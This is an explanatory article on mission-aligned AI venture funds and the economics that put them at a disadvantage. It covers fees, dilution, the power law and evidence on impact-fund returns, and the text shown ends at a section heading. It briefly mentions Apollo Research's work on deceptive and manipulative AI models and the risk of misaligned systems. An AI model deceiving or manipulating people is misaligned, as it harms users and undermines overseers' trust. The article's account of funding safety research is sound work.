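# Mission-aligned and public-interest venture funds for AI

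## What is a mission-aligned AI fund, and how does venture capital work?

Juniper Ventures is a San Francisco investment firm that buys shares only in very young companies working on AI assurance, which covers products and services that test, audit, monitor, certify or insure AI systems. Its first fund opened in 2024. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other safety-critical equipment, has committed $2.5 million to the second. The second fund's first three investments were in Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive and manipulative behaviour in AI models; Alien Labs, which builds tools that verify the identity of people and of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own); and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI environments for people and organisations with sensitive data.

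A mission-aligned fund invests for returns and also for a stated public purpose that limits or directs what it buys. Juniper runs funds of this kind. How strictly the purpose limits a fund depends on how it is worded. MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page where the firm seeks future founders among AI safety researchers, lists energy, hardware and physical networking as assurance infrastructure, along with the audits and insurance an outsider would expect.

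A public-interest fund is a mission-aligned fund whose money or control comes mainly from a charity, foundation or government. An example is Mozilla Ventures, which the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation set up with $35 million. Having a foundation among its backers is not enough to make a fund public-interest. The Ford Foundation invested in ex/ante, a $33 million fund for technology that protects privacy and personal control, alongside former Google chief Eric Schmidt and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Neither mission-aligned nor public-interest funds are common. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* found few dedicated investment vehicles for what its sources call "good AI".

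Several related kinds of funding have similar names. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund makes grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and takes no ownership in what it supports. The funding for Seldon Labs, which trains and supports new AI security companies, is partly a grant and partly an investment. Donors' charitable money buys a stake in Seldon Labs, and any return goes back to the donor's balance at Manifund, the charity that handles the transaction.

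Ethical investors in listed shares exclude some companies, or hold shares and press management to change. ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm* describes a coalition of more than 60 investors, with over $11 trillion between them, that urges technology companies to weigh human rights in their use of AI. But someone who buys a listed share usually buys it from another shareholder, so the company gets no money from the sale. A venture fund buys new shares from the company itself, which gives the company money to spend.

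Ordinary AI funds also invest in AI start-ups, but without a public purpose. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one such fund, 224 Ventures, which has more than $100 million and invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in early-stage AI start-ups. Other funds support good causes by backing AI tools for medicine or climate, whereas mission-aligned AI funds try to change how AI itself is built and controlled.

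### From the first cheque to the last payout

Venture funds settled on the limited partnership as their legal form decades ago, and Pollman describes how it works in *Adventure Capital*. A limited partner is an investor, such as a pension fund or foundation, that supplies money but does not choose the investments. The general partner is the manager, who chooses the investments and earns a yearly fee and a share of the profit. The partnership usually lasts ten to twelve years, and the manager must turn the holdings back into cash before it ends.

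*Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025) draws on the records of about 2,000 private funds administered with software from the company Carta. The median venture manager charges 2% a year while the fund is investing, takes 20% of the profit, and contributes 1.7% of the fund's capital.

Suppose a fund has $50 million. At the median rates, its manager contributes $850,000 and collects $1 million a year in fees in the early years. Say the fees total $8 million over the fund's life, leaving $42 million to invest in companies, and the fund eventually sells its shares for $150 million. The investors first get back their $50 million, and the manager then takes $20 million of the $100 million profit. The investors end with $130 million, or 2.6 times what they put in, although the shares sold for almost 3.6 times what the fund paid for them. Running costs take a larger share of small funds,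 about 3.4% of a fund of $1–10 million in its first five years, compared with 1% of a fund above $100 million.

A fund's first investment in a start-up can be small. The Safe AI Fund (SAIF), founded by Geoff Ralston, the former head of the start-up school Y Combinator, offers $100,000. McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* sets out the terms. The start-up gets the money at once, and the fund gets its shares later, when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The fund's shares are priced as though the company were worth no more than $10 million, so the $100,000 buys about 1%, or more if the company is worth less.

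That 1% shrinks as the company raises more money. A growing company raises money in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on) and issues new shares in each, which reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company. This reduction is called dilution. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) covers more than 1,000 recent rounds at software companies and found that the median company sold 18% of itself at seed, 18% at Series A and 12% at Series B. After all three rounds, a 1% holding becomes 1% × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.88, or 0.59%. The holding doesn't lose value as long as the company's valuation rises faster than the investor's percentage falls. At Walker's median Series B valuation of $191 million, that 0.59% is worth about $1.1 million on paper, eleven times the original investment.

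An investor who wants to keep the full 1% has to buy more shares in every round, and this gets expensive. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, raised $7 million in its seed round. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* later announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion, with Juniper among the many investors. Keeping a 1% stake through that round alone would have taken $1.5 million, or fifteen times the size of a SAIF cheque.

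Venture funds invest in stages, even though the early price is much lower, because a small first investment helps them learn which companies merit more money. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) illustrates this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected payoff is $100, so it isn't worth funding. Suppose a cheap test has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. The project's expected payoff would then be $1,000, which is $890 more than it costs. Since a good result comes only one time in ten, an investor should pay up to $89 for the test. An early venture cheque pays for such a test. Most of the tests fail, and the fund puts its larger sums into the few companies that pass.

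Investors usually receive preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if the company sells for a low price. They also negotiate for board seats and vetoes over major decisions. These rights are the obvious way to write a public purpose into a deal, though an investor with a 1% stake has little power to negotiate for many of them.

The fund gets its money out when either another company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange, and any gain before then is an estimate.

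Investors judge a fund's results by two numbers. The multiple is the money returned divided by the money invested, regardless of how long it took. The internal rate of return, or IRR, is the yearly rate at which the invested money would have had to grow to produce the payouts on the dates they were made. If C_t is the payment in year t, negative when investors pay in and positive when they receive money, the IRR is the rate r at which the sum of C_t / (1 + r)^t is zero. Tripling money in five years gives an IRR of 24.6%, compared with 11.6% over ten years and 7.6% over fifteen. If a fund's mission leads its companies to take longer to produce returns, its IRR falls even if its multiple stays the same.

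Both numbers can be based on paper values. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026), which covers 2,775 funds, reports that values have risen for six quarters while cash payouts remain scarce. Fewer than a fifth of the funds that started in 2017 and 2018 have paid investors back the amount they put in. No AI fund founded since 2023 is old enough to have a final result, so for years to come, claims about these funds' performance will mostly depend on valuations.

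### The power law

One or two investments supply most of a venture fund's return, a pattern the industry calls the power law. Kerr and colleagues measured it across American start-ups that first took venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced roughly half of the total gross return. They had to estimate many of the exit values, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. The best-known case is Google, in which the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999 and held a stake worth over $4 billion by 2005.

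Investors seem unable to pick the rare winners in advance. At one large and successful firm, partners' scores for companies at the time of first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. If funds can't recognise winners early, it makes sense to back only companies that could become enormous, because smaller successes won't cover the losses from failures. A sound business that will triple in value and then level off is therefore a poor venture investment.

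The same pattern appears between funds. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports a median multiple of 1.33 for funds started in 2019, with 1.9 at the 75th percentile and 3.01 at the 90th. AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026) reports a median of 1.12 after five years for 2021 funds.

In 1946, Georges Doriot, a Harvard professor, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, founded American Research and Development, the earliest serious venture fund in the United States. They had public-service motives and wanted to back companies working on technology from the war. In Pollman's account, one holding, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, produced most of the fund's gains over a quarter of a century. The firm's public-service ethos discouraged financial incentives, which disappointed the staff and investors, and kept it from dropping companies that were doing badly. Regulation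 also hurt the firm because it had listed its own shares. A conglomerate bought it in 1972. By then the industry was copying private partnerships that paid their managers out of profits.

### Three purposes, and how they collide

Mission-aligned AI funds pursue three broad purposes, separately or mixed. AI assurance, Juniper's field, is the most common among the funds named so far.

Plural AI means AI built by many developers on varied, often open, designs and under more than one kind of control. Mozilla Ventures mostly fits this category. Large investors show some interest in it. Paul Fehlinger of the Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit that has consulted more than 60 institutions, told ImpactAlpha that demand is rising for systems that support pluralism and human oversight, though he thinks the investment case is still at an early stage. *Building The CI Corporation*, from the Collective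 Intelligence Project, argues that ordinary venture finance confines money to certain technologies and a narrow set of stakeholders. Kerr and colleagues offer some support from the energy industry, where venture investors tried biofuels and solar power, found that the plants were slow and expensive to prove, and mostly went back to technologies that are cheap to test.

The third purpose is slower and more careful AI development, especially at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. None of the funds described above advertises this purpose.

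A fund such as SAIF can serve one of these purposes and damage another. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI with air travel and online commerce, which he says grew because people came to trust them. He warns that without similar work to build trust in AI, "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". His *Accelerating Safely*, the fund's founding statement, says that whether to accelerate is "no longer the question". If he is right about trust, every success of an assurance fund removes a reason to wait. Someone who wants slower development might still welcome the tools because they
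 expect the systems to be built anyway, but could hardly expect SAIF to slow development.

Goodfire is a technical example of this. Its methods for looking inside a model also help build better models. The company reports using them to halve the rate at which a language model made things up, which makes the model both safer to rely on and easier to sell.

Plural AI can also conflict with the other two. With more developers, more parties would have to agree to any slowdown, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Demanding audits are harder on a small open project than on a frontier lab, which can spread the cost over a vast business. Some investments are also hard to classify. In 2024 Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought a small stake in the frontier lab Anthropic (ImpactAlpha has reported its size as both $5 million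 and $7.5 million). The purchase helped a more cautious challenger to the market leader, which is good for plurality and perhaps for safety, but it also put money into the AI race.

*Steering the Singularity* (Nadeem, 2026) sorts investors by the position they take rather than by what they buy. Its four types are Accelerator, Guardian, Neutral Investor and Bridge Builder, each with expectations about how a company should govern itself and who should oversee it. The paper claims that venture capital already governs AI, because the incentives, control rights and deadlines in its contracts shape how companies test, disclose and release their models. This is plausible because venture contracts do contain such terms.

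The evidence is weaker than the claim requires. Nadeem compares public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Scale AI, and half of these are listed companies or part of one, where a venture investor has no special influence. Nadeem describes the paper as offering a conceptual framework and propositions to test "rather than causal estimates". The labels are still useful for asking what a fund is trying to be. Taken at their plain meaning, both "Accelerator" and "Guardian" could fairly describe SAIF, which suggests that the types are tendencies more than separate groups.

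### Market returns, or less

Most disputes over these funds are about whether investors are supposed to give up any financial return. Ralston says they are not, since people who back safety start-ups "are chasing returns" and the public benefit follows as a side effect. Many investors also hope that profit and public benefit go together. Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, reports that 73% of 56 venture investors think companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially. The sample is small, and the organisations that ran the survey promote responsible AI. The survey also measures investors' opinions, not the returns they have earned.

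The alternative is concessionary capital, whose owner knowingly accepts a lower expected return, a longer wait or more risk for a public purpose. Both strategies raise the question of additionality, the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. If assurance companies pay market returns, ordinary funds will invest in them too, as several did in Goodfire's large round, and the mission-aligned investor's money may change little. A concessionary investor can fund companies that others will not, but has to show that the public benefit is worth the return given up and that the company needed the help. Ralston himself concedes that purely profit-driven approaches are unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival.

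"Market return" is also an ambiguous promise because returns vary so much between venture funds. In Carta's figures, the top tenth of funds from almost every starting year since 2017 have an IRR above 20%, while the 75th percentile never exceeds 15.5%. A mission-aligned fund that doubled its investors' money would beat three-quarters of the funds started in 2019, but would still look concessionary to a limited partner who had hoped for a top-tenth fund.

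## Why does a fund that favours caution start behind?

Mission-aligned funds buy shares in the same market as ordinary venture funds, and often ask the same limited partners for money. They start behind for five reasons. People who never pay for safety still benefit from it. Careful work takes longer. A mission may rule out the one company that would have produced most of the fund's return. When a company sells new shares, investors who can't keep buying end up with a smaller stake. Small funds also earn small fees, which leaves them less money to compete with much richer rivals. The last two problems affect any small fund, whatever its purpose, including Mozilla Ventures and ex/ante.

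The numbers in the worked examples below are invented, except where a source is named. The examples show how each mechanism works, not what such funds have earned.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

A company can't charge customers more than its product is worth to them. Suppose a tool for testing AI models costs $8 million a year to provide. It saves the developers who buy it $5 million a year in failures and lawsuits, and saves the public $20 million a year in accidents and fraud. The tool is worth $25 million a year in total, about three times its cost. But the developers won't pay more than $5 million for it, so the company loses at least $3 million a year and no fund seeking a market return will back it.

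The same gap makes carelessness look profitable. A developer that skips testing saves money, and if strangers suffer most of the damage, it never appears in the developer's accounts. Schwarz's *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* argues that this happens with military AI start-ups, where investors gain from disrupting the defence market while some of the harm falls on communities where armies use the products. Pollman's *Adventure Capital* also treats the social costs of start-ups as an unsolved problem. It calls for more systematic study of how start-ups affect employees, customers and users, so the size of these costs is still largely a guess.

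Almost every useful invention benefits some people who don't pay for it, but many still make money. An investor cares whether the paying customers' share of the benefit covers the cost. If the testing tool saved developers $12 million a year instead of $5 million, the company could earn up to $4 million a year while the public still got its $20 million benefit for free.

Some safety products do have customers like that. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) covers the third quarter of 2026, when the total number of these deals fell for the second quarter in a row. A bank that buys protection against attacks on its chatbot is protecting itself, so it has a reason to pay. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon mostly protects people who will never do business with the developer. The seed deals are also evidence of expected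 sales, not actual ones. So this reply is good for security tools but much weaker for the dangers that most worry safety-minded investors. Liability law or compulsory audits could make developers bear some of the public's $20 million, and they would then pay more for the tool.

### The price of waiting

When an investment pays out once, at the end, its internal rate of return is

IRR = M^(1/T) − 1

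where M is the multiple and T is the number of years. A threefold return is 20.1% a year over six years and 9.6% a year over twelve. An investor who wants 20% a year for twelve years needs 8.9 times the money back, because 1.2^12 = 8.9.

Short delays also lower returns. If a company would sell for three times the investor's money after six years, delaying the sale by six months for extra testing lowers the IRR from 20.1% to 18.4%. The company would have to sell for nearly 10% more to make up for this. Testing could raise the sale price that much, for instance by preventing a failure that would have driven customers away, but the investor has to judge this in advance.

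Start-ups are under pressure to grow quickly long before they are sold. Schwarz describes funding rounds 12 to 18 months apart, and at each one a start-up should have a higher valuation and still look capable of rapid growth. A company with 18 months of cash that spends six months on extra tests loses a third of its time to show that growth. Schwarz connects this pressure to "blitzscaling", the investor Reid Hoffman's term for putting speed ahead of efficiency when the future is uncertain and accepting the mistakes that follow. A fund's few winners may have to return 50 or 100 times the investment within about ten years to make up for the rest.

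Schwarz bases this argument on investors' own writings and earlier research on venture capital. The argument explains well why investors push for speed, but Schwarz doesn't measure how often speed causes harm. The industry's own figures and commentary support the claim that companies are under pressure. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), which a data company and the American venture trade association publish jointly, reports on the first half of the year that the time between rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies, and that companies which raised money at high valuations must now grow fast or accept a lower valuation next time.

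The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, whom Pollman cites in *Adventure Capital*, found that venture funds back less than 1% of the companies started in the United States each year, though these make up nearly half of those that reach the stock market. A careful AI company with modest growth could be a good business and still be a poor fit for venture funding. If it took that funding anyway, its problem would be the kind of money it took, and funds with longer lives are one possible answer.

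There is good reason to think IRR exaggerates the cost of waiting. An investor who triples her money in six years has to put it somewhere for the next six. If she can earn only 5% a year on it, by year twelve she has 4.02 times her original money, a return of 12.3% a year over the whole period. A patient investor who waited twelve years to triple his money earned 9.6% a year. The gap is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 10.5 between their original IRRs. A foundation that doesn't need the cash soon might reasonably accept that gap for the sake of its mission, though it would still end up with a quarter less money.

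Ordinary funds are also waiting for exits. PitchBook-NVCA counted 945 private American start-ups worth at least $1 billion in mid-2026, with a combined value of $5.3 trillion on paper, and few had a clear route to a sale or listing. But limited partners also see exceptions such as Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that was four years old when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion.

### Missing the big winner

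Suppose a fund invests equal amounts in 20 companies. Thirteen return nothing, five return twice the money invested, one returns ten times and one returns fifty times. A second fund is identical except that its mission rules out the fifty-times company, so it invests in another company that returns twice the money.

| Return on each stake | Ordinary fund: stakes | Ordinary fund: returned | Fund with the exclusion: stakes | Fund with the exclusion: returned |
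|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 2x | 5 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 10x | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 50x | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole fund | 20 | 70 (3.5x) | 20 | 22 (1.1x) |

One exclusion cuts the fund's return from 3.5x to 1.1x, and fees reduce it further. If each fund raised $50 million and had $42 million left to invest after fees, the ordinary fund's investors would end with about $128 million after the manager took 20% of the profit. The cautious fund's investors would get back about $46 million, a loss even though the portfolio made a small gain.

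The numbers are invented, but real venture returns are similarly lopsided. Schwarz cites an industry estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of returns, which is close to what Kerr and colleagues found for American start-ups.

The example assumes the worst possible luck, because the mission rules out the winner and the replacement is mediocre. Neither the fund manager nor whoever writes the mission can identify the winner in advance. If the excluded companies are no better on average than the rest, the replacement has the same small chance of returning fifty times the money, and the fund's expected return stays at 3.5x. An exclusion lowers the expected return only when the excluded companies are more likely to be winners, relative to their price, than the companies that remain.

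In AI, a rule against investing in frontier labs has turned out to be that kind of exclusion. SpaceX, which merged with the frontier lab xAI early in 2026, went public at a value of $1.7 trillion, more than three-quarters of the value of all American venture exits in the first half of the year. PitchBook-NVCA expected the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to be worth more together than all American venture exits since 2000. Anthropic went public in November, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The three foundations that bought Anthropic shares in 2024 had decided that their purposes allowed it. A fund meant to slow the frontier labs down would have found the purchase much harder to justify.

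A narrow mission also makes a fund riskier by leaving it fewer companies to back. Suppose one company in twenty becomes a giant, and the fund can't tell which. A fund with 20 companies has a 36% chance of owning no giant (0.95^20). If the mission leaves only ten companies worth backing, the chance rises to 60%. The expected return is the same in both cases, but the smaller portfolio is much more likely to disappoint, and a manager whose first fund disappoints may never raise a second.

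### When an exclusion costs nothing

All of this assumes a fixed price for the excluded company, but a higher price lowers an investor's return. Suppose demand from other investors raises the price of the fifty-times company to five times the figure in the table. If the company does just as well as before, it now returns ten times the money, so the ordinary fund makes 1.5x and the exclusion costs 0.4x instead of 2.4x. At 25 times the price in the table, the company returns only 2x, the same as its replacement, so the exclusion costs nothing, and at any higher price the fund with the exclusion does better.

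So anyone defending a constrained fund needs to show that other investors overpay for what its mission excludes or neglect what it favours. Investors certainly pay more for AI start-ups. The table gives PitchBook-NVCA's median valuations of American start-ups, before new investment, for the first half of 2026.

| Round | AI companies | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million | 1.9 |
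| Series B | $267 million | $134 million | 2.0 |
| Series C | $648 million | $398 million | 1.6 |
| Series D and later | $4,250 million | $644 million | 6.6 |

The gap between late-stage valuations of AI and non-AI companies has widened quickly. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that the median AI company at Series D or later was valued at roughly three times its non-AI peers. It also found that outcomes at this stage cluster closer to the median, and that a large gain requires an enormous sale price. For example, a new investor who bought at Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion would have needed the company to reach about $48 trillion to make fifty times their money. A fund that refuses to invest in a frontier lab at such a price gives up far less potential gain than one that refused when the lab was young.

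AI companies may be worth their high prices, though, because they grow faster. In the same data, their median valuation rose 2.2 times from one round to the next, compared with 1.6 times for other companies. But those valuations are also based on what investors paid, so the increases don't show whether the prices are right. PitchBook-NVCA warns that even if AI succeeds, a few companies will earn most of the returns, and many investors who paid high prices for the others will lose out.

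Some managers of small funds already invest on the theory that most investors overlook some bargains. In a *Venture Monitor* interview sponsored by the law firm Dentons, Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures complained that many investors crowd into a "commodity middle" of similar AI products. She thinks small funds can beat the market with less obvious ideas. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures described companies that grow and generate cash but look like "zombies" in a venture portfolio because they are out of fashion. Both were explaining why people should invest in funds like theirs, and neither gave return figures.

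Zullo's zombies also show why buying cheaply may not be enough. A venture fund needs someone to pay more for its shares before the partnership ends. If investors overlook a company in year two and still overlook it in year ten, the fund can't sell the shares it bought cheaply. The exclusion costs nothing only if other investors change their minds in time, or if the company earns enough cash to pay its investors directly.

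The argument also depends on the fund's purpose. AI assurance was probably neglected when Juniper's first fund opened in 2024, but that is harder to argue now that Goodfire is worth $1.25 billion and AI security accounts for a third of cybersecurity seed deals. Ordinary investors can also buy any bargains they spot, so a mission-aligned manager has an advantage only by knowing something they don't, perhaps through close contact with safety researchers. That advantage will shrink as the field becomes popular.

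### Dilution

A 10% stake falls to 4.1% after four rounds that each dilute it by 20%, because 10% × 0.8^4 = 4.1%. After ten such rounds it is 1.1%. Suppose a $50 million fund hopes one company will pay back the whole fund. The company would have to sell for $1.2 billion if the fund held 4.1%, or $4.7 billion if it held 1.1%.

The fund could protect its stake by buying 10% of every new round, but that would use up most of its money. The median American round in the first half of 2026 was $19.4 million at Series A, $40 million at Series B, $74 million at Series C and $150 million at Series D or later, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Buying a tenth of all four rounds would take $28.3 million, two-thirds of the $42 million the fund has to invest. That would leave less than $14 million for its first stake in this company and all its other investments.

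Ten rounds at the usual 12 to 18 months apart would take ten to fifteen years, as long as a typical venture partnership lasts or longer. AI companies can raise rounds faster, and those that train their own models need very large sums. By mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion in venture money and OpenAI $181.9 billion. An investor who wanted to keep a 1% stake in Anthropic through all its rounds would have had to put in about $1.2 billion.

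The calculation overstates the harm dilution does to investors in successful companies. These companies' later rounds usually dilute less, because the new money is small compared with what the company is already worth. If a company has four rounds at 20% and then six at 10%, a 10% stake ends at 2.2%, twice what ten rounds at 20% would leave. A shrinking percentage also does no harm if the share price rises fast enough. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 diluted existing holders by only 6.7%, and the valuation before the new money was 157% higher than three months earlier.

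Dilution does serious damage when a company struggles. If it has to sell new shares at a lower price, it must sell more of them, and the new investors can demand to be paid first when the company is sold. In a *Venture Monitor* essay, J.P. Morgan notes that start-ups without a strong AI story or a leading position still find it hard to raise money, and that many do not disclose the terms of their rounds. Undisclosed terms often go with falling valuations or special protection for new investors. A small early investor with no cash left can do little about such terms. A company that has spent its money on caution, and grown less as a result, is more likely to face them.

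How much this matters depends on the fund's purpose. A company that sells audits doesn't have to train giant models, so it may need only a few funding rounds. One that wants to build an open alternative to the frontier labs' models probably needs many, which would leave its first investors owning very little of it.

### Small funds among giants

The median American venture fund that finished raising money in the first half of 2026 had $10.8 million, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The usual 2% annual management fee gives a fund of that size $216,000 a year to pay staff, lawyers and accountants and to search for investments. The average fund had $188.1 million, because a few very large funds pull the average up. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion across seven funds in those six months. If it charged 2% on the full amount, it would collect $284 million a year.

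Limited partners increasingly favour the largest firms. Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital together raised 48.1% of all new American venture money in the first half of the year. Concentration was even greater in the first quarter, when five firms raised 73.1% of new commitments, according to the first-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Firms raising their first fund got $3.4 billion across 53 funds in the half-year, a pace that would leave them well below the $11.4 billion that first-time funds raised in 2025. PitchBook-NVCA attributes this to caution rather than a lack of good new managers. Limited partners have had little cash back from their older funds and are saving what they have for firms they already trust. Nearly all mission-aligned AI funds are new, so they are raising money at a bad time.

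The companies these funds want to influence have become very expensive. AI companies raised 86% of the money that investors put into American start-ups in the first half of 2026 ($355.9 billion of $412.7 billion), up from 65.5% in 2025, although they accounted for only about 43% of deals. PitchBook's AI category is broad and includes the payments company Stripe. Rounds of at least $100 million accounted for 87.5% of all the money. In the first quarter, five companies raised $195.6 billion.

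Later figures show slightly less concentration, though AI and very large rounds still take most of the money. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in American venture money over the first three quarters. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) gives AI's worldwide share in the third quarter as almost two-thirds. *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (AlleyWatch, 2026) found that rounds of at least $100 million took 68% of the $20.83 billion raised by American start-ups that month. The sources count in different ways, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

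Even first funding rounds can be too large for a typical venture fund. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) lists a $300 million seed round for Walden Robotics, a company founded that year to build factory robots. The round was 28 times the size of the median venture fund.

Large firms can also offer founders more than money. Dua says many fast-growing start-ups prefer firms with their own teams for sales, marketing and hiring. She thinks a small fund has to win founders over with its partners, ideas and personal attention. Competing for staff is at least as hard. An Anthropic employee with $1 million in shares early in 2026 had more than $2 million on paper three months later. An assurance start-up that wants to hire such a person can offer shares in a much smaller company and work that may matter more to them. Some people will take that offer,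 but the start-up can't plan on finding many.

An early American policy shows what can happen when rules keep funds small. In 1958 Congress created Small Business Investment Companies, private funds with cheap government loans and tax advantages. To get the most help, a fund could be no larger than $450,000. It also couldn't put more than $60,000 into one company or pay its investment staff in stock options. Most of these funds were short of capital, as Pollman recounts in *Adventure Capital*, and most gave up on technology. By 1966 only 3.5% of the companies they backed worked in applied science. Costly registration rules and double taxation hurt them too, so their size explains only part of the failure. In the 1960s the financier Arthur Rock and a partner avoided all these restrictions by raising just over $3 million from about thirty wealthy people. They backed only about a dozen companies.

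Rock's fund was small even by the standards of later decades, and small funds have a major advantage in that they can recover their money from much smaller sales. A $10.8 million fund with a 4.1% stake in a company gets all its money back if the company sells for $264 million. A $10 billion fund with the same stake would need a sale at $244 billion, and only a handful of start-ups have ever been worth that much. Zullo makes the same point about his own firm, for which a billion-dollar sale "can be transformational". A small mission-aligned fund can therefore do well from sound, medium-sized companies that much larger funds have no reason to want. It still has to own enough of them and find buyers for them before its ten- or twelve-year term ends.

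## How much return have impact funds given up, and what did it buy?

Mission-aligned AI funds have no final results yet, so the evidence on how much return funds give up for a mission comes from older impact funds, which aim for a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) found that these funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than similar venture funds. Later work that adjusts for risk finds no clear gap between impact funds and other private funds.

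### The 4.7-point gap

Barber and colleagues used records from Preqin, a company that collects data on private funds. Their sample has 4,659 funds that started between 1995 and 2014 and invested in start-ups or growing private companies. To find the impact funds, they searched news articles for related keywords, took names from four existing lists, and added funds that invested mainly in very poor countries. They read the descriptions of the resulting 323 candidates and dropped 146 that didn't state a social goal alongside the financial one. Another 18 fell outside the period or had no investor data, which left 159 impact funds.

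This is a strict test. A fund that invests in health care purely for profit fails it, even if patients benefit. Funds that passed include the North Texas Opportunity Fund, which looked for companies in neglected parts of the region, especially southern Dallas, and a London fund that built care homes for the elderly.

Preqin had IRRs for only 76 of the impact funds. Those 76 averaged 3.7% a year, compared with 11.6% for 1,207 ordinary funds. That comparison is unfair because impact funds were rare in the late 1990s, when 22 ordinary funds earned more than 100% a year. Impact funds also invest more in Africa and Latin America. Barber and colleagues used regressions to compare similar funds. The gap was 9.9 percentage points after they allowed for size, starting year and the manager's number of earlier funds. It fell to 4.7 points when they also allowed for region and industry, and stricter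 versions gave 4.7 to 5.4. The 4.7-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 9.2 points.

With a gap of 4.7 percentage points, a dollar invested for ten years grows to $2.67 (at 10.3% a year) instead of $4.05 (at 15%). Investors in real impact funds gave up less than this, because ordinary funds usually earned less than 15% and no fund keeps the whole dollar invested for ten years. With the same controls, impact funds returned $0.36 less per dollar invested than ordinary funds, and $0.19 less with the strictest controls. On a $50 million fund, the shortfall would be about $10 million to $18 million.

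### Did investors accept this knowingly?

Investors who earned low returns didn't necessarily agree to them. They may have been unlucky, or believed a manager who promised both profit and public benefit. So Barber and colleagues also studied the choices investors made while each fund was raising money, before anyone knew what it would return.

For each year, they paired every active investor with every fund that was raising money, more than three million pairs in all, and recorded whether the investor bought in. They forecast each fund's return from what investors could have known then, mainly the results of the manager's earlier funds. An investor choosing in 1995, for example, could look at how funds from 1983 to 1990 had done. A statistical model then estimated how much a better forecast raised the chance of investment, and how much a social goal did. The ratio gives the return that investors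 would give up for the social goal:

willingness to pay = effect of the social goal / effect of expected return

The model ranks each fund's return among funds of the same year and region, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the main version, the average investor would accept an expected rank 0.18 lower (0.591 / 3.354) from an impact fund. They were indifferent between an impact fund expected to reach the 41st percentile and an ordinary fund expected to reach the 59th. Those 18 percentile points are worth about 3.7 percentage points of IRR. In a version that lets different types of investor make different forecasts, the difference is 13 percentile points, or 2.5 percentage points of IRR.

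Rough forecasts make investors seem less interested in returns than they are, which inflates this method's estimate of their willingness to pay. Barber and colleagues corrected for this by moving every forecast halfway towards the average. To check whether some investors chose impact funds only because the best venture firms had turned them away, they also removed those firms from the choices of investors who had no history with them. This barely changed the result.

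Barber and colleagues doubt that investors expected impact funds to do as well as other funds, because those who had already invested in an impact fund were more likely to choose another. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since a fund takes about ten years to finish and an investor can commit to the next one long before learning how the last one did.

Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds gave up the most return, 2.5 to 6.2 percentage points a year. University endowments, corporations, private pension funds and wealth managers showed no measurable willingness to accept lower returns. North American investors gave up 1.6 to 2.2 points on average, while the estimates for European investors start at about 4.2.

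Much of this willingness comes from outside pressure. American law pushes banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods near them, and politicians want public pension funds to create local jobs. These investors strongly prefer local impact funds. A San Francisco fund that backs AI testing tools would do little to help an Ohio bank meet its legal duty to its own neighbourhood.

Foundations are the most natural backers of a public-interest AI fund, but they were willing to give up only six or seven places in some versions of the analysis and nothing measurable in another. American foundations have a charitable mission, which in the main version raises the number of places an investor will give up by 27, but they are also subject to laws requiring prudent financial management, which lower it by 24. The data end in 2014, and in 2015 the American tax authorities confirmed that foundations may accept lower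 returns on investments that serve their charitable purpose, so foundations may be more willing to do so now.

### Adjusting for risk

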